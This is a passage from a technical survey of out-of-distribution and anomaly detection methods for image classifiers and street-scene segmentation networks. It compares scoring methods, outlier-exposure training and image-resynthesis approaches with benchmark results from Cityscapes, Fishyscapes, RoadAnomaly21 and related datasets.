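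With the MSP, six of the ten groups are below 50% on every network, so the networks tend to be more confident about those unknown species than about images of their own classes. MaxLogit is still below 50% in five of the 30 combinations of group and network. This is probably because an unknown fish closely resembles some known fish and gets a confident label, while many ImageNet images belong to classes that overlap or are hard to define. Microorganisms may be easier to detect because they look less like anything in ImageNet.

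### Several known objects in one photograph

A photograph can also contain several known objects. For such images, a multi-label network computes a separate probability for each class with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-f_k})$, so the probabilities need not add up to one. Applying softmax to the logits instead would give a person and a bicycle about 50% each, even if both are clearly visible, and the resulting low MSP would suggest uncertainty.

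Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC and on COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. The unknown images came from 20 ImageNet-21K classes, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants. On Pascal VOC, MaxLogit raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 90.9% and cut the FPR95 from 82.3% to 35.6%. On COCO, the AUROC rose from 70.7% to 90.3%. The average of all the logits did little better than chance on either dataset, so the useful signal is the logit of the best-matching class.

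These gains are larger than those on ImageNet, even though Pascal VOC has only 20 classes. But the MSP is a weak baseline here because the network was not trained with a softmax. The sigmoid always increases with the logit, so ranking images by their highest sigmoid probability would give the same order as MaxLogit. The experiment mainly shows that class probabilities should not be forced to sum to one when an image can contain several classes.

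With the sigmoid, unlike the softmax, training also controls the overall level of the logits, which should help MaxLogit.

### Comparing the whole pattern of probabilities

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to repair the softmax approach directly, with a method they call KL matching. It relies on each class having a typical pattern of probabilities. A husky, for example, might usually share its probability with several similar breeds. For each class $k$, the method averages the probabilities of all validation images that the network labels $k$. This gives a template $d_k$, with an entry $d_{k,c}$ for every class $c$. The anomaly score of a new image is its distance from the closest template:

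$$s_{\text{KL}}(x)=\min_k\sum_c p_c(x)\log\frac{p_c(x)}{d_{k,c}}$$

In the example with 1,000 classes, the dog's probability is spread over ten breeds. If the template for one of those breeds has the same spread, the distance is zero and the dog counts as normal. The unknown object has 29% on one class and the rest spread thinly. If images with that label normally have 99% on that class, the object is about 2.7 away from the template, so the method ranks the two images correctly without using the logits.

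On ImageNet-1K, KL matching scored slightly higher than MaxLogit in AUROC (88.7% against 87.2%) and clearly higher in AP (59.7% against 45.8%). Most of the gain in AP came from the blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues judged the two methods similar and preferred MaxLogit because it needs no validation images.

KL matching is also slower, since it compares every image with every template. In Huang and Li's timing test, it took about 21 minutes, compared with three for the MSP. But it had the lowest miss rate of the existing methods they tried (54%, compared with 77% for the MSP). With few classes, the templates seem to make detection worse. On the CIFAR-10 near sets, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 79.2%, almost nine points below the MSP.

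### Why Mahalanobis distance failed at 1,000 classes

Another family of detectors works with the features, the list of numbers from which the last layer of the network computes the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $z$ lie from the average features $\mu_k$ of the nearest class:

$$\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where they vary little. If the features hardly vary in some direction, the matrix has a very high condition number, which is the ratio of its largest variance to its smallest. The calculation then divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every rounding error. With 1,000 classes, Hendrycks and colleagues kept getting results that were not valid numbers.

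Later work shows that this was a fault of the calculation, not a limit of the method. Huang and Li got it to run with 1,000 classes, but it took 145 minutes and reached an average AUROC of only 62.0%. Wang and colleagues used only the features from the last layer instead of combining several layers. On the same type of network and the same unknown plants, they reached 85.7%, compared with Huang and Li's 46.3%.

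### What can serve as an outlier

Outlier exposure needs training images that contain none of the known classes. For CIFAR-10, almost any photograph qualifies. A network with thousands of classes has labels for most things people photograph, so a random web image probably contains one of them. Training the network to be unsure about that image would work against the ordinary classification loss. Huang and Li say that building an outlier set for such a network could be prohibitive.

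Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that removing the known classes by hand is also difficult. They reviewed 2,597 ImageNet-1K validation images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class. Their annotators, who could use descriptions from a language model and reverse image search, found a known class in 962, confirmed that 655 showed something outside the list, and could not decide on the other 980. Even among the 474 images that the earlier project had marked as belonging to no ImageNet-1K class, 197 did show one.

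The same problem affects test sets. Wang and colleagues point out that the texture images labelled "bubbly" overlap with the ImageNet class "bubble". They also find that many scenes in Huang and Li's test sets are indistinguishable from familiar ImageNet images. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts this as an error.

Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure with training outliers from classes that are not among the test anomalies. For CIFAR, they took other ImageNet classes and removed 203 that were too similar to the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes.

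| AUROC, MSP → outlier exposure | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% → 94.8% | 90.7% → 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% → 88.3% | 77.8% → 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% → 84.8% | 90.1% → 89.0% |

With 200 ImageNet classes, most of the benefit disappears, and detection on the far sets gets slightly worse. The number of classes may not be the main cause, because the gain on the near sets is larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. ImageNet photographs are also larger and more varied than CIFAR images, and the other 800 classes may cover too little of what lies outside the 200.

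Zhang and colleagues did not run outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K. They found it hard to collect training outliers that did not overlap with the test anomalies, and they knew of no outlier exposure method that had worked at that scale.

### MOS and ViM

Huang and Li's own method, MOS, does without an outlier set by letting the known classes serve as outliers for each other. It divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gives each group its own softmax with an extra class called "others". A photograph of a dog trains the animal group to name the breed and trains the other seven groups to answer "others". The anomaly score is the lowest probability of "others" in any group:

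$$s_{\text{MOS}}(x)=\min_{g}\,p^{\,g}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

A dog that could be any of ten breeds no longer causes a false alarm. The probability may be split among the breeds, but little of it goes to "others" in the animal group, so the anomaly score is low. An unknown object should get a high probability of "others" in every group.

Huang and Li retrained only the last layer and lost almost no accuracy (75.16% against 75.20%). Their method, MOS, had an average miss rate of 40%, compared with 54% for KL matching. As the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000, the miss rate on unknown plants rose by less than five points with MOS, but from 21% to 63% with the MSP. Grouping the classes at random still beat the MSP on three of the four test sets, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from training an "others" class rather than from grouping similar classes.

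ViM, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no retraining. It starts from the observation that the last layer discards part of the information in the features when it turns them into logits. An unknown object can have ordinary logits but features that vary in directions where those of familiar images hardly vary. ViM finds the main directions of variation in the training images, measures the length $r(x)$ of whatever part of a new image's features lies outside them, and treats that length as the logit of an extra class:

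$$f_0=\alpha\,r(x),\qquad s_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\frac{\exp f_0}{\exp f_0+\sum_k\exp f_k}$$

The constant $\alpha$ makes the average extra logit on training images equal to their average largest logit. In the earlier example, if the extra logit were 12 for the dog and 15 for the unknown object, the extra class would get a probability of 0.09 for the dog and more than 0.99 for the object. Ranking images by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by the energy score plus $f_0$.

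On the same type of network that Huang and Li used, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 79.3% for MaxLogit. It did best on textures (98.9%). On unknown plants it scored 89.3%, below KL matching's 93.0%. Wang and colleagues note that the plants' features have the smallest component outside the main directions.

Neither method had a clear lead when Zhang and colleagues tested both on ImageNet-1K:

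| AUROC on ImageNet-1K | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| KL matching | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |

MOS did worse than the MSP on both kinds of unknown image, although Li also co-wrote this comparison. The MOS network classified known images less accurately than the network used for the other scores (72.8% against 76.2%), so its training may not match the original. ViM scored best in the table on the far sets and nearly worst on the near sets. An average over several test sets can therefore favour ViM or count against it, depending on how many of the sets are easy.

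Near-misses are still hard to detect in 2026. Rozumnyi and colleagues turned their 655 confirmed images into a test set and tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers. They also tested models that match images with text. Every combination accepted at least 51% of the unknown images when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance did best on six of the eight classifiers, but their lead over the next-best detector was small. The test is deliberately severe, because people had mistaken every image in it for an ImageNet-1K class.

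### What carries over to roads

StreetHazards has 12 training classes and BDD-Anomaly has 15, so a long class list can't explain why MaxLogit beats the MSP on them. Competition between classes can still explain it, and it happens inside objects as well as at borders. For example, a pixel on a distant vehicle might get 50% for truck and 50% for bus. Most borders are between classes that look nothing alike, such as car and road, so a shorter class list would not remove them.

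The published averages don't show how much of the pixel-level gain comes from borders and how much from look-alike classes. To separate the two, one could train the same network twice on the same street images, once with a coarse class list and once with a fine one, and score border pixels separately from the rest. Mapillary Vistas would suit this test because it has more classes than Cityscapes. If look-alike classes matter, MaxLogit's lead inside objects should be larger with the finer list.

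On a road, how closely an anomaly resembles a known class probably matters more than the number of classes. A sofa doesn't closely resemble any of the 19 Cityscapes classes, but a tractor resembles a truck, much as an unknown fish resembles a known one. The image-level results suggest that MaxLogit will help less with the tractor than with the sofa.

A short class list also makes it easier to collect examples of outliers. Most indoor objects, foods and animals have no class in Cityscapes, so general photo collections contain many usable examples once cars and people are removed. That advantage shrinks with open-vocabulary models, which can compare a pixel with thousands of class names.

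## Training the network on examples of outliers

MaxLogit and the MSP depend on the logits that ordinary training produces for an unknown object, such as a sofa. Outlier exposure changes those logits by training the network on objects outside its class list and penalizing confident predictions on them. In image classification, the outliers are separate photographs. A street scene can contain both known and unknown objects, so researchers have to choose where the outlier pixels come from, what surrounds them, and which loss to apply to them.

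### Void pixels from Cityscapes

The easiest outliers to obtain are already in the training set. Blum and colleagues used the void pixels of Cityscapes, which ordinary training ignores. They trained one network to maximize softmax entropy on those pixels and another to classify them as a twentieth class, whose probability served as the anomaly score. They trained a third with a Dirichlet loss.

| AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Web (June 2019) | Cityscapes mIoU |
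|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, no outliers | 2.9% / 44.8% | 15.4% / 39.8% | 23.8% / 37.8% | 80.3% |
| Entropy training on void | 1.7% / 30.6% | 27.5% / 23.6% | 43.9% / 20.6% | 79.0% |
| Void class | 10.3% / 22.1% | 45.0% / 19.4% | 56.8% / 14.7% | 70.4% |
| Dirichlet training on void | 34.3% / 47.4% | 31.3% / 84.6% | 43.6% / 78.2% | 70.5% |

Entropy training helped on the pasted objects, but on the real photographs of Lost and Found it lowered AP from 2.9% to 1.7%. The void class did better on all the test sets but lowered mIoU by about ten points. A dropout network trained without outliers did about as well as the void class, with an AP of 9.8% on Lost and Found and 48.7% on Static.

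The streets in Static and Web are Cityscapes images, so everything except the pasted object looks like the training data. Lost and Found shows other streets, and the void class produced many false alarms where the scenery differed from Cityscapes. The void pixels all come from the same cities and camera, so a network can learn what the void regions of those streets look like without learning much about unknown objects in general.

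### Dirichlet training

Softmax gives a single set of class probabilities per pixel, whereas a Dirichlet network predicts how plausible each possible set is. The exponentials of its logits are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, $\alpha_k=\exp f_k$. With two classes, the parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give an average of 50–50, but the first distribution is concentrated around an even split, while the second makes every split equally plausible. In principle, this distinguishes a pixel on the border between two known classes, which should get a concentrated distribution, from a pixel on an unknown object, which should get a flat one.

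Blum and colleagues trained the network with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\text{KL}(\text{Dir}(\alpha_{\text{in}})\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha(x)))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\text{KL}(\text{Dir}(\mathbf 1)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha(x')))\big]+\text{cross-entropy}$$

where KL measures how far the network's distribution lies from a target. For a known pixel, the target has a parameter of about 99 for the correct class and about 1 shared among the others. For a void pixel, every parameter is 1. The anomaly score is the entropy of the predicted Dirichlet distribution. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the void target amounts to pushing every logit to zero. The loss therefore controls the overall level of the logits, which ordinary classification loss leaves free.

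The Dirichlet network had the highest AP of the methods compared on Lost and Found. Blum and colleagues took this as support for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because the network's score maps distinguished anomalies from scenery that merely looked unfamiliar. But its FPR95 there was slightly worse than the untrained score's, and on the images with pasted objects it flagged about 80% of normal pixels to reach 95% recall. Training was also unstable, and the classifier converged only after the team started most of the network from existing weights and reduced the two Dirichlet terms to a tenth of their weight.

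### Maximum entropy on COCO photographs

Bevandić and colleagues had already taken outliers from outside Cityscapes, first using whole ImageNet photographs and later pasting ImageNet crops into road scenes. But each ImageNet photograph is labeled with only one object. If a dog stands in front of a parked car, marking the whole picture as an outlier trains the network to treat cars as outliers. COCO has outlines for objects of 80 classes, so a program can discard any picture that contains an object from a known class.

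Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, removed COCO images with people, cars, traffic lights or other Cityscapes objects, along with any image under 480 pixels high or wide. This left 46,751 images. Starting from a finished Cityscapes network, they trained for four more epochs, each with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and 297 random COCO images. The loss applies the image-level version of outlier exposure to pixels:

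$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac1{19}\sum_{c=1}^{19}\log p_c(x')\right]$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.9, the outlier term has nine times the weight of the ordinary one. Suppose the network gives an outlier pixel a 90% probability of being "person" and splits the rest equally among the other 18 classes. The pixel's outlier loss is about 4.9, compared with a minimum of $\log 19$, or about 2.94. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c-1/19$, so each training step lowers the "person" logit and slightly raises the others until all 19 are equal.

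The anomaly score is the softmax entropy divided by $\log 19$, which puts it between 0 and 1. Before the extra training, the "person" pixel scores 0.21, so it looks less anomalous than a border pixel split evenly between car and road, which scores 0.24. Training can push an unknown object's score towards 1, while a pixel split between only two classes cannot score above 0.24.

Raising the entropy on outliers may also raise it on some known pixels, so Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk added a second step. A threshold turns the scores into patches, and a logistic regression, which they call a meta classifier, predicts whether each patch is a real detection. Its inputs include the patch's size, the ratio of its interior to its boundary, and the averages and variances of several uncertainty measures within it. With both steps, they report 52% fewer detection errors than the best baseline. A patch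 counts as correct if it overlaps an unknown object by even one pixel, so this figure doesn't measure how accurately the patches outline objects.

### How much the choice of outliers matters

For the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, Chan and colleagues tested the void-class and maximized-entropy methods on the same images. For the maximized-entropy method, they used the entropy as the score, without the logistic regression.

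| AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) | Lost and Found (test, road only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 28.0% / 72.0% | 15.7% / 16.6% | 5.6% / 40.5% | 30.1% / 33.2% |
| Void class | 36.8% / 63.5% | 9.2% / 41.5% | 11.7% / 15.3% | 4.4% / 47.0% |
| Maximized entropy, COCO outliers | 85.5% / 15.0% | 85.1% / 0.8% | 44.3% / 37.7% | 77.9% / 9.7% |

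Training on COCO outliers gives an average precision (AP) above 85% on both of the benchmark's own tracks. Training on void pixels gives a lower AP than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline on both obstacle datasets. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk blame the void data, which they found too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes to prepare a network for other datasets.

The source of the outliers can't account for the whole difference. The void-class method used an older network with an Xception backbone and an mIoU of 80.3%, while maximized entropy used a WideResNet38 backbone with an mIoU of about 90%. The losses also differ. The gap looks even larger between the 1.7% that Blum and colleagues measured for entropy training and the 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21, but those two figures also come from different test images. A fair test would be to train the same network twice with the same loss,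 once on void pixels and once on COCO.

Training on COCO outliers also does not give the best result on every measure. On the Fishyscapes validation images, maximized entropy flags 37.7% of normal pixels at 95% recall, only slightly fewer than the MSP, while the void class flags 15.3%. Maximized entropy apparently gives high scores to most of the small objects in these images but misses parts of others.

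The comparison with the MSP is more reliable because both used the same WideResNet38 design. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison on a newer network. The researchers used DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels, and added a segmentation decoder that reached an mIoU of 83% on Cityscapes.

| AP / FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found (road only) |
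|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 42.7% / 4.3% | 60.2% / 12.9% |
| Softmax entropy | 42.7% / 4.3% | 36.9% / 14.9% |
| Maximized entropy, COCO outliers | 81.5% / 1.0% | 85.4% / 1.2% |

Better features alone bring MaxLogit to 42.7% AP on RoadObstacle21, compared with 15.7% for MSP on the older network. Outlier training still nearly doubles MaxLogit's AP. MaxLogit and softmax entropy have the same AP to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, but this hardly matters given their large gap to maximized entropy. The newer encoder did not improve maximized entropy on this dataset, where it had reached 85.1% on the older network.

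### PEBAL and the option to abstain

In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) object to training a network to maximize uncertainty. Known objects that are hard to label also lie close to the boundary between classes, so this training can make the network uncertain about them too. In their examples, the entropy-trained network gives trees and bushes high anomaly scores. They also object to using whole COCO photographs. These usually have labels only for anomalous objects, so the outlier loss is computed without any known pixels from the same image, which they found made training unstable.

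PEBAL cuts out COCO objects along their outlines and pastes them into Cityscapes street scenes as outliers, so each training image contains both inlier and outlier pixels. It can vary the objects' position and appearance, which gives an almost unlimited supply of scenes.

The network has a twentieth output for abstaining, which means declining to choose a known class. For a pixel of known class $y$, the abstention loss is

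$$\ell_{\text{abstain}}=-\log\left(p_y+\frac{p_{20}}{a}\right),\qquad a=E^2$$

The paper prints logits where this formula has probabilities, presumably by mistake, since the logarithm of a negative logit is undefined. $E$ is the energy score computed over the known classes only. If the network puts all its probability on abstaining, the loss is $\log a$. For a road pixel with an energy of −12, $a$ is 144 and this loss is about 5. For a pixel on a pasted sofa with an energy of −3, $a$ is 9 and the loss is about 2.2. Training thus penalizes abstaining less where no known class has a high logit. Earlier work on abstention used a single fixed penalty for all images, which Tian and colleagues consider too crude for scenes with both near and distant objects.

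This only works if the energy already separates known pixels from outliers, so a second loss trains it to do so:

$$\ell_{\text{energy}}=\sum_{\text{known}}\max(0,\,E-m_{\text{in}})^2+\sum_{\text{outlier}}\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E)^2$$

Known pixels incur a loss if their energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers incur one if theirs is below the higher limit $m_{\text{out}}$. Like the Dirichlet loss, this loss controls the overall level of the logits. Because the penalty $a$ is a square, it is smallest at an energy of zero and would rise again for an outlier with a clearly positive energy, which the limits have to prevent.

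A third loss penalizes large absolute energies and differences in energy between neighbouring pixels, to keep the detections sparse and smooth. At test time, the anomaly score is the slightly blurred energy, not the probability of abstaining. The abstention output therefore matters mainly because it affects the logits of the known classes during training.

Tian and colleagues report the best results of the time for PEBAL on four benchmarks. Shoeb and colleagues, however, list it with an AP of 5.0% on RoadObstacle21, well below the MSP's 15.7%. Its FPR95 there is somewhat better than the MSP's (12.7% against 16.6%), so the low AP comes from normal road pixels with very high scores. This may be because PEBAL learns its energy limits on Cityscapes roads, and gravel or wet leaves may fall outside them. Training on COCO objects does not by itself guarantee a good detector.

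### DenseHybrid and residual pattern learning

A network can also keep its 19 classes and learn a separate output $q(x)$, the probability that a pixel is an outlier. This works for objects that resemble the training outliers, but nothing in the loss determines what the output does with other objects. DenseHybrid, by Grcić and colleagues, adds the energy score to cover those cases:

$$s_{\text{hybrid}}=\log q(x)+E(x)$$

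For known pixels, training minimizes $-\log p_y-\log(1-q)$, so the network learns to predict the correct class and assign a low outlier probability $q$. For outliers, it minimizes $-\log q+\log\sum_k\exp f_k$, multiplied by a weight. The second term lowers the logits of all known classes together, which raises the energy.

The two parts can make up for each other's errors. For example, an unfamiliar object may resemble no training outlier, so $q$ barely responds to it, while another object may resemble a car and get high logits.

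| Pixel | $q$ | Energy | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.01 | −12.0 | −16.6 |
| Border between car and road | 0.01 | −8.7 | −13.3 |
| Object that resembles a car | 0.99 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Object unlike any training outlier | 0.05 | −3.0 | −6.0 |

The energy alone would rank the border above the car-like object. The separate output alone would give the unfamiliar object a 5% chance of being an outlier, so a threshold on that output might well miss the object. The sum of the two ranks both objects above both known pixels, but it still fails on an object that resembles a known class and none of the training outliers.

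On StreetHazards, DenseHybrid had an AP of 30.2% and an FPR95 of 13.0%, compared with 19.7% and 56.2% for the network that used only a separate outlier output. FPR95 improved much more than AP, as would be expected if the energy mainly helps detect objects that the outlier output misses.

Four members of the PEBAL team went on to develop residual pattern learning (RPL), which leaves the segmentation network untouched. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, attach a small trainable block to a frozen network. If $z$ stands for the frozen features and $h$ for the final layers that turn features into logits, the block produces a correction $r$, and the method computes a second set of logits:

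$$\tilde f=h(z+r)$$

Training keeps the corrected output close to the original on known pixels and teaches the block to produce a correction that raises the energy on pasted outliers. The anomaly score comes from the corrected logits, while the class labels still come from the original ones. Another loss compares features across different surroundings, so that the block also learns to separate outliers from known objects in settings other than the city streets it trained on.

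Liu and colleagues illustrate RPL's gain over PEBAL with five scenes. PEBAL misses the anomaly in one and marks known objects as anomalous in three, while RPL finds all the anomalous objects without false alarms. These are selected examples, but in them PEBAL gives high anomaly scores to ordinary parts of the scene, the same fault that its low AP on RoadObstacle21 shows.

### The cost to segmentation accuracy

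Blum and colleagues attribute the void class's drop in mIoU to the special training it needs. The SegmentMeIfYouCan results list an mIoU of 80.3% for the void class, but that is probably the network's mIoU before retraining.

Maximized entropy lowered mIoU much less, from 90.3% to 89.3%, after only four epochs at a low learning rate. Tian and colleagues had warned that training on images without any known objects could damage the recognition of known classes, but the one-point loss suggests that the damage is small with this training procedure. PEBAL retrains only the final classification block, which limits how much the known classes can change. RPL avoids the problem because its class labels come from the frozen network.

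Testing only on Cityscapes may understate how much accuracy a network loses when it is retrained on outliers, because the loss could be much larger on unfamiliar streets. Blum and colleagues also measured mIoU on a mixture of foggy streets, WildDash and Mapillary Vistas. The original network scored 45.5% and the one trained for entropy on void pixels scored 35.8%, while on Cityscapes the two differ by only 1.3 points. Outliers may not be the only cause, since any retraining on Cityscapes alone can narrow the range of scenes a network handles well.

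### Recognizing the outliers or noticing the unknown

COCO contains many of the objects that benchmarks treat as unknown. Its 80 classes include the elephants in RoadAnomaly21 and all 12 kinds of object in Fishyscapes Static, such as aeroplanes and televisions. A network trained on COCO outliers may therefore have learned to flag elephants in particular, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it detects objects that no dataset contains.

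Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk reply that their network saw none of the test objects, because the training and test datasets are separate. Separate datasets share no photographs, but they can contain the same kinds of object. They acknowledge that the test data contains dogs and the COCO images contain cats, which look similar, but add that other test objects, such as traffic cones, inflated plastic bags and styrofoam, are new to the network.

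A rough check is possible because Chan and colleagues report separate RoadAnomaly21 results for images that contain only animals, only vehicles or only other anomalies. Image resynthesis serves as a comparison because it used no outlier data.

| AP / FPR95 | Animals (59 images) | Vehicles (23 images) | Other, such as cones and tents (11 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 25.2% / 75.6% | 30.2% / 71.9% | 26.1% / 57.7% |
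| Image resynthesis | 51.4% / 26.5% | 57.8% / 25.6% | 40.4% / 55.1% |
| Maximized entropy, COCO outliers | 92.2% / 7.2% | 79.0% / 17.8% | 51.6% / 18.3% |

Maximized entropy achieves an AP 67 points higher than the MSP on animals but only 26 points higher on the other anomalies. The objection predicts this pattern, since COCO has many photographs of animals and no class for cones or tents. Because most of the test images show animals, the overall AP of 85.5% overstates how well the method finds objects unlike those in COCO.

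But recognition can't be the whole explanation. On cones, tents and similar objects, the method still has twice the AP of the MSP, and it cuts the FPR95 from 57.7% to 18.3%. It also reaches an AP of 85.1% on RoadObstacle21, which includes objects with no COCO class, such as sleighs and tree stumps, though its stuffed toys fit COCO's "teddy bear" class. The evidence from the "other" column is thin because it rests on 11 images. The vehicle column is hard to interpret because jet skis, rickshaws and carriages can resemble known vehicles, which makes them difficult for any detector.

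Shoeb and colleagues suggest that training on many outliers may teach a network what objects look like in general. They still consider overfitting to the training outliers the main concern, and they note that methods use different outlier datasets, while little research examines how this choice affects the results. The most direct test would be to remove all animals from the COCO outliers, retrain, and see whether the AP on animals falls towards the AP on other objects. A smaller drop would support the idea that the network has learned what objects look like in general.

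If engineers can list likely obstacles, training on them is sensible, because the reason a detector flags an elephant doesn't matter for driving. The objection is that a benchmark score may not predict how well the detector will flag objects that nobody listed.

Pasted training outliers can also resemble test outliers in how they were added to the image. PEBAL trains on objects pasted into Cityscapes images, much like those in Fishyscapes Static, so it could do well on that test by detecting traces of the pasting. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes out of their survey partly for this reason.

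### Synthetic outliers and training without any

Generated outliers would avoid the overlap with COCO's classes, because they wouldn't come from photographs of objects such as dogs. Galesso and colleagues describe generators and real images as the two established sources of outliers. A generator could produce only object-sized patches, which a program would then paste into real street images. This would avoid having to generate outliers as large and detailed as whole urban scenes, which Blum and colleagues considered impossible. The patches would still need enough variety to keep the network from memorizing them, as networks did with artificial noise in image classification.

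By 2025, some methods without any outlier training had become competitive. The survey by Shoeb and colleagues gives these results:

| AP / FPR95 | Outlier training | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found (road only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 88.9% / 0.3% | 85.1% / 4.5% |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 87.1% / 0.2% | 78.7% / 2.1% |
| Maximized entropy (original network) | Yes | 85.1% / 0.8% | 77.9% / 9.7% |

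PixOOD has the highest AP of the three on both datasets, but the methods use different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that outliers are useless. In the survey, the six entries with the highest AP on RoadObstacle21 all trained on outliers. The survey also lists one of them, RbA, without outlier training. Training on outliers raised RbA's AP from 87.9% to 95.1% and cut its FPR95 from 3.3% to 0.08%. RbA scores whole masks instead of single pixels, so its gain may not carry over to ordinary segmentation networks. However, maximized entropy on DINOv2 also improved greatly over the untrained scores.

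Outlier training can also be used alongside other improvements. Galesso and colleagues developed a detector that combines predictions based on different amounts of surrounding context. It doesn't require training on outliers, but they found that adding outlier exposure improved it further.

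## Comparing the scene with a reconstruction or with stored features

The detectors described so far depend on how a classifier responds to an unknown object. Two other groups of methods check whether the image resembles the training data. Reconstruction methods build a second version of the scene that should contain only familiar things, then mark where it differs from the photograph. Feature methods measure how far the network's inner-layer features are from those of ordinary streets. The main methods of both kinds leave the segmentation network unchanged, so its mIoU stays the same.

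### Why a plain autoencoder fails

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. One trained only on ordinary streets should make small errors on a road and large ones on a sofa. But the autoencoder that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on StreetHazards was hardly better than a random score (an FPR95 of 91.7%, against 95% for random), partly because it rebuilt even ordinary streets poorly.

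Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, describe another problem with autoencoders, which tend to learn general image compression and so return a lower-quality copy of any image, including its unknown objects. The reconstruction error then depends largely on how much fine detail a surface has, so a leafy tree can have a larger error than a plain box on the road.

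### Image resynthesis

Lis and colleagues avoid this by rebuilding the scene from the predicted labels alone. If the network labels a box as "road", the label map doesn't show the box, and a generator trained to turn label maps into street images draws asphalt in its place.

The label map also lacks the colours and textures of familiar objects, so a red car may be grey in the rebuilt image. Subtracting the rebuilt image from the photograph would flag most of the street. Instead, a second network, the discrepancy network, takes both images and the label map as input and learns which differences matter.

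The discrepancy network trains without unknown objects. A program randomly changes the labels of some objects in a correctly labelled Cityscapes scene (a car might become a person) and generates an image from the altered label map. The network learns to mark the outlines of the altered objects. This imitates a segmentation network giving an unknown object a familiar label.

The method had a higher AUROC than dropout and ensembles on Lost and Found and on RoadAnomaly, a dataset introduced in the same paper. Versions of the discrepancy network without the label map or without the rebuilt image did worse but remained competitive, so the rebuilt image is only one source of the method's success. An implausible label map, such as one with a small patch of "person" in the middle of a road, may be informative by itself.

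### Adding uncertainty to the comparison

SynBoost builds on image resynthesis. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, distinguish three things that a segmentation network can do with an unknown object:

| Network's response | Example | Softmax uncertainty | Rebuilt image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong label for the whole object | Bird labelled "person" | Low | Shows a person, so the difference is clear |
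| Several labels | Dog split into "person", "vegetation" and "terrain" | High | Too garbled for a useful comparison |
| The label of the background | Box labelled "road" | Low | Shows road, so the difference is clear |

Uncertainty helps in the middle case and resynthesis in the other two, so SynBoost gives its comparison network both kinds of information. Besides the softmax entropy, it uses the softmax distance $D$ and the perceptual difference $V$:

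$$D=1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)},\qquad V=\sum_i\frac{1}{M_i}\left\|F^{(i)}(x)-F^{(i)}(r)\right\|_1$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest class probabilities. An even split between two classes gives $D=1$, while probabilities of 90% and 5% give $D=0.15$. $V$ compares the photograph $x$ with the rebuilt image $r$ using the $M_i$ features $F^{(i)}$ from each layer $i$ of an image classifier. These features reflect shape and content more than exact colour. The final anomaly score is a weighted average of the comparison network's output and the three maps.

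The team also changed the training. Randomly swapped labels imitate only the case where the whole object gets one wrong label, so they added the void regions of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies. SynBoost therefore does train on outliers, though only in the comparison network. An ablation on the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, averaged over five training runs, shows what each part contributes:

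| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SynBoost | 55% | 40% |
| Without the final averaging | 58% | 66% |
| Without the uncertainty maps | 39% | 64% |
| Without the uncertainty maps or void training | 15% | 63% |
| Image resynthesis with the same segmentation and generator networks | 6% | 48% |

Void training and the uncertainty maps together account for most of the gain in AP. The final averaging slightly lowers AP but greatly reduces false alarms at high recall. Di Biase and colleagues explain that the comparison network is overconfident, and that averaging in the weaker scores corrects some of its errors.

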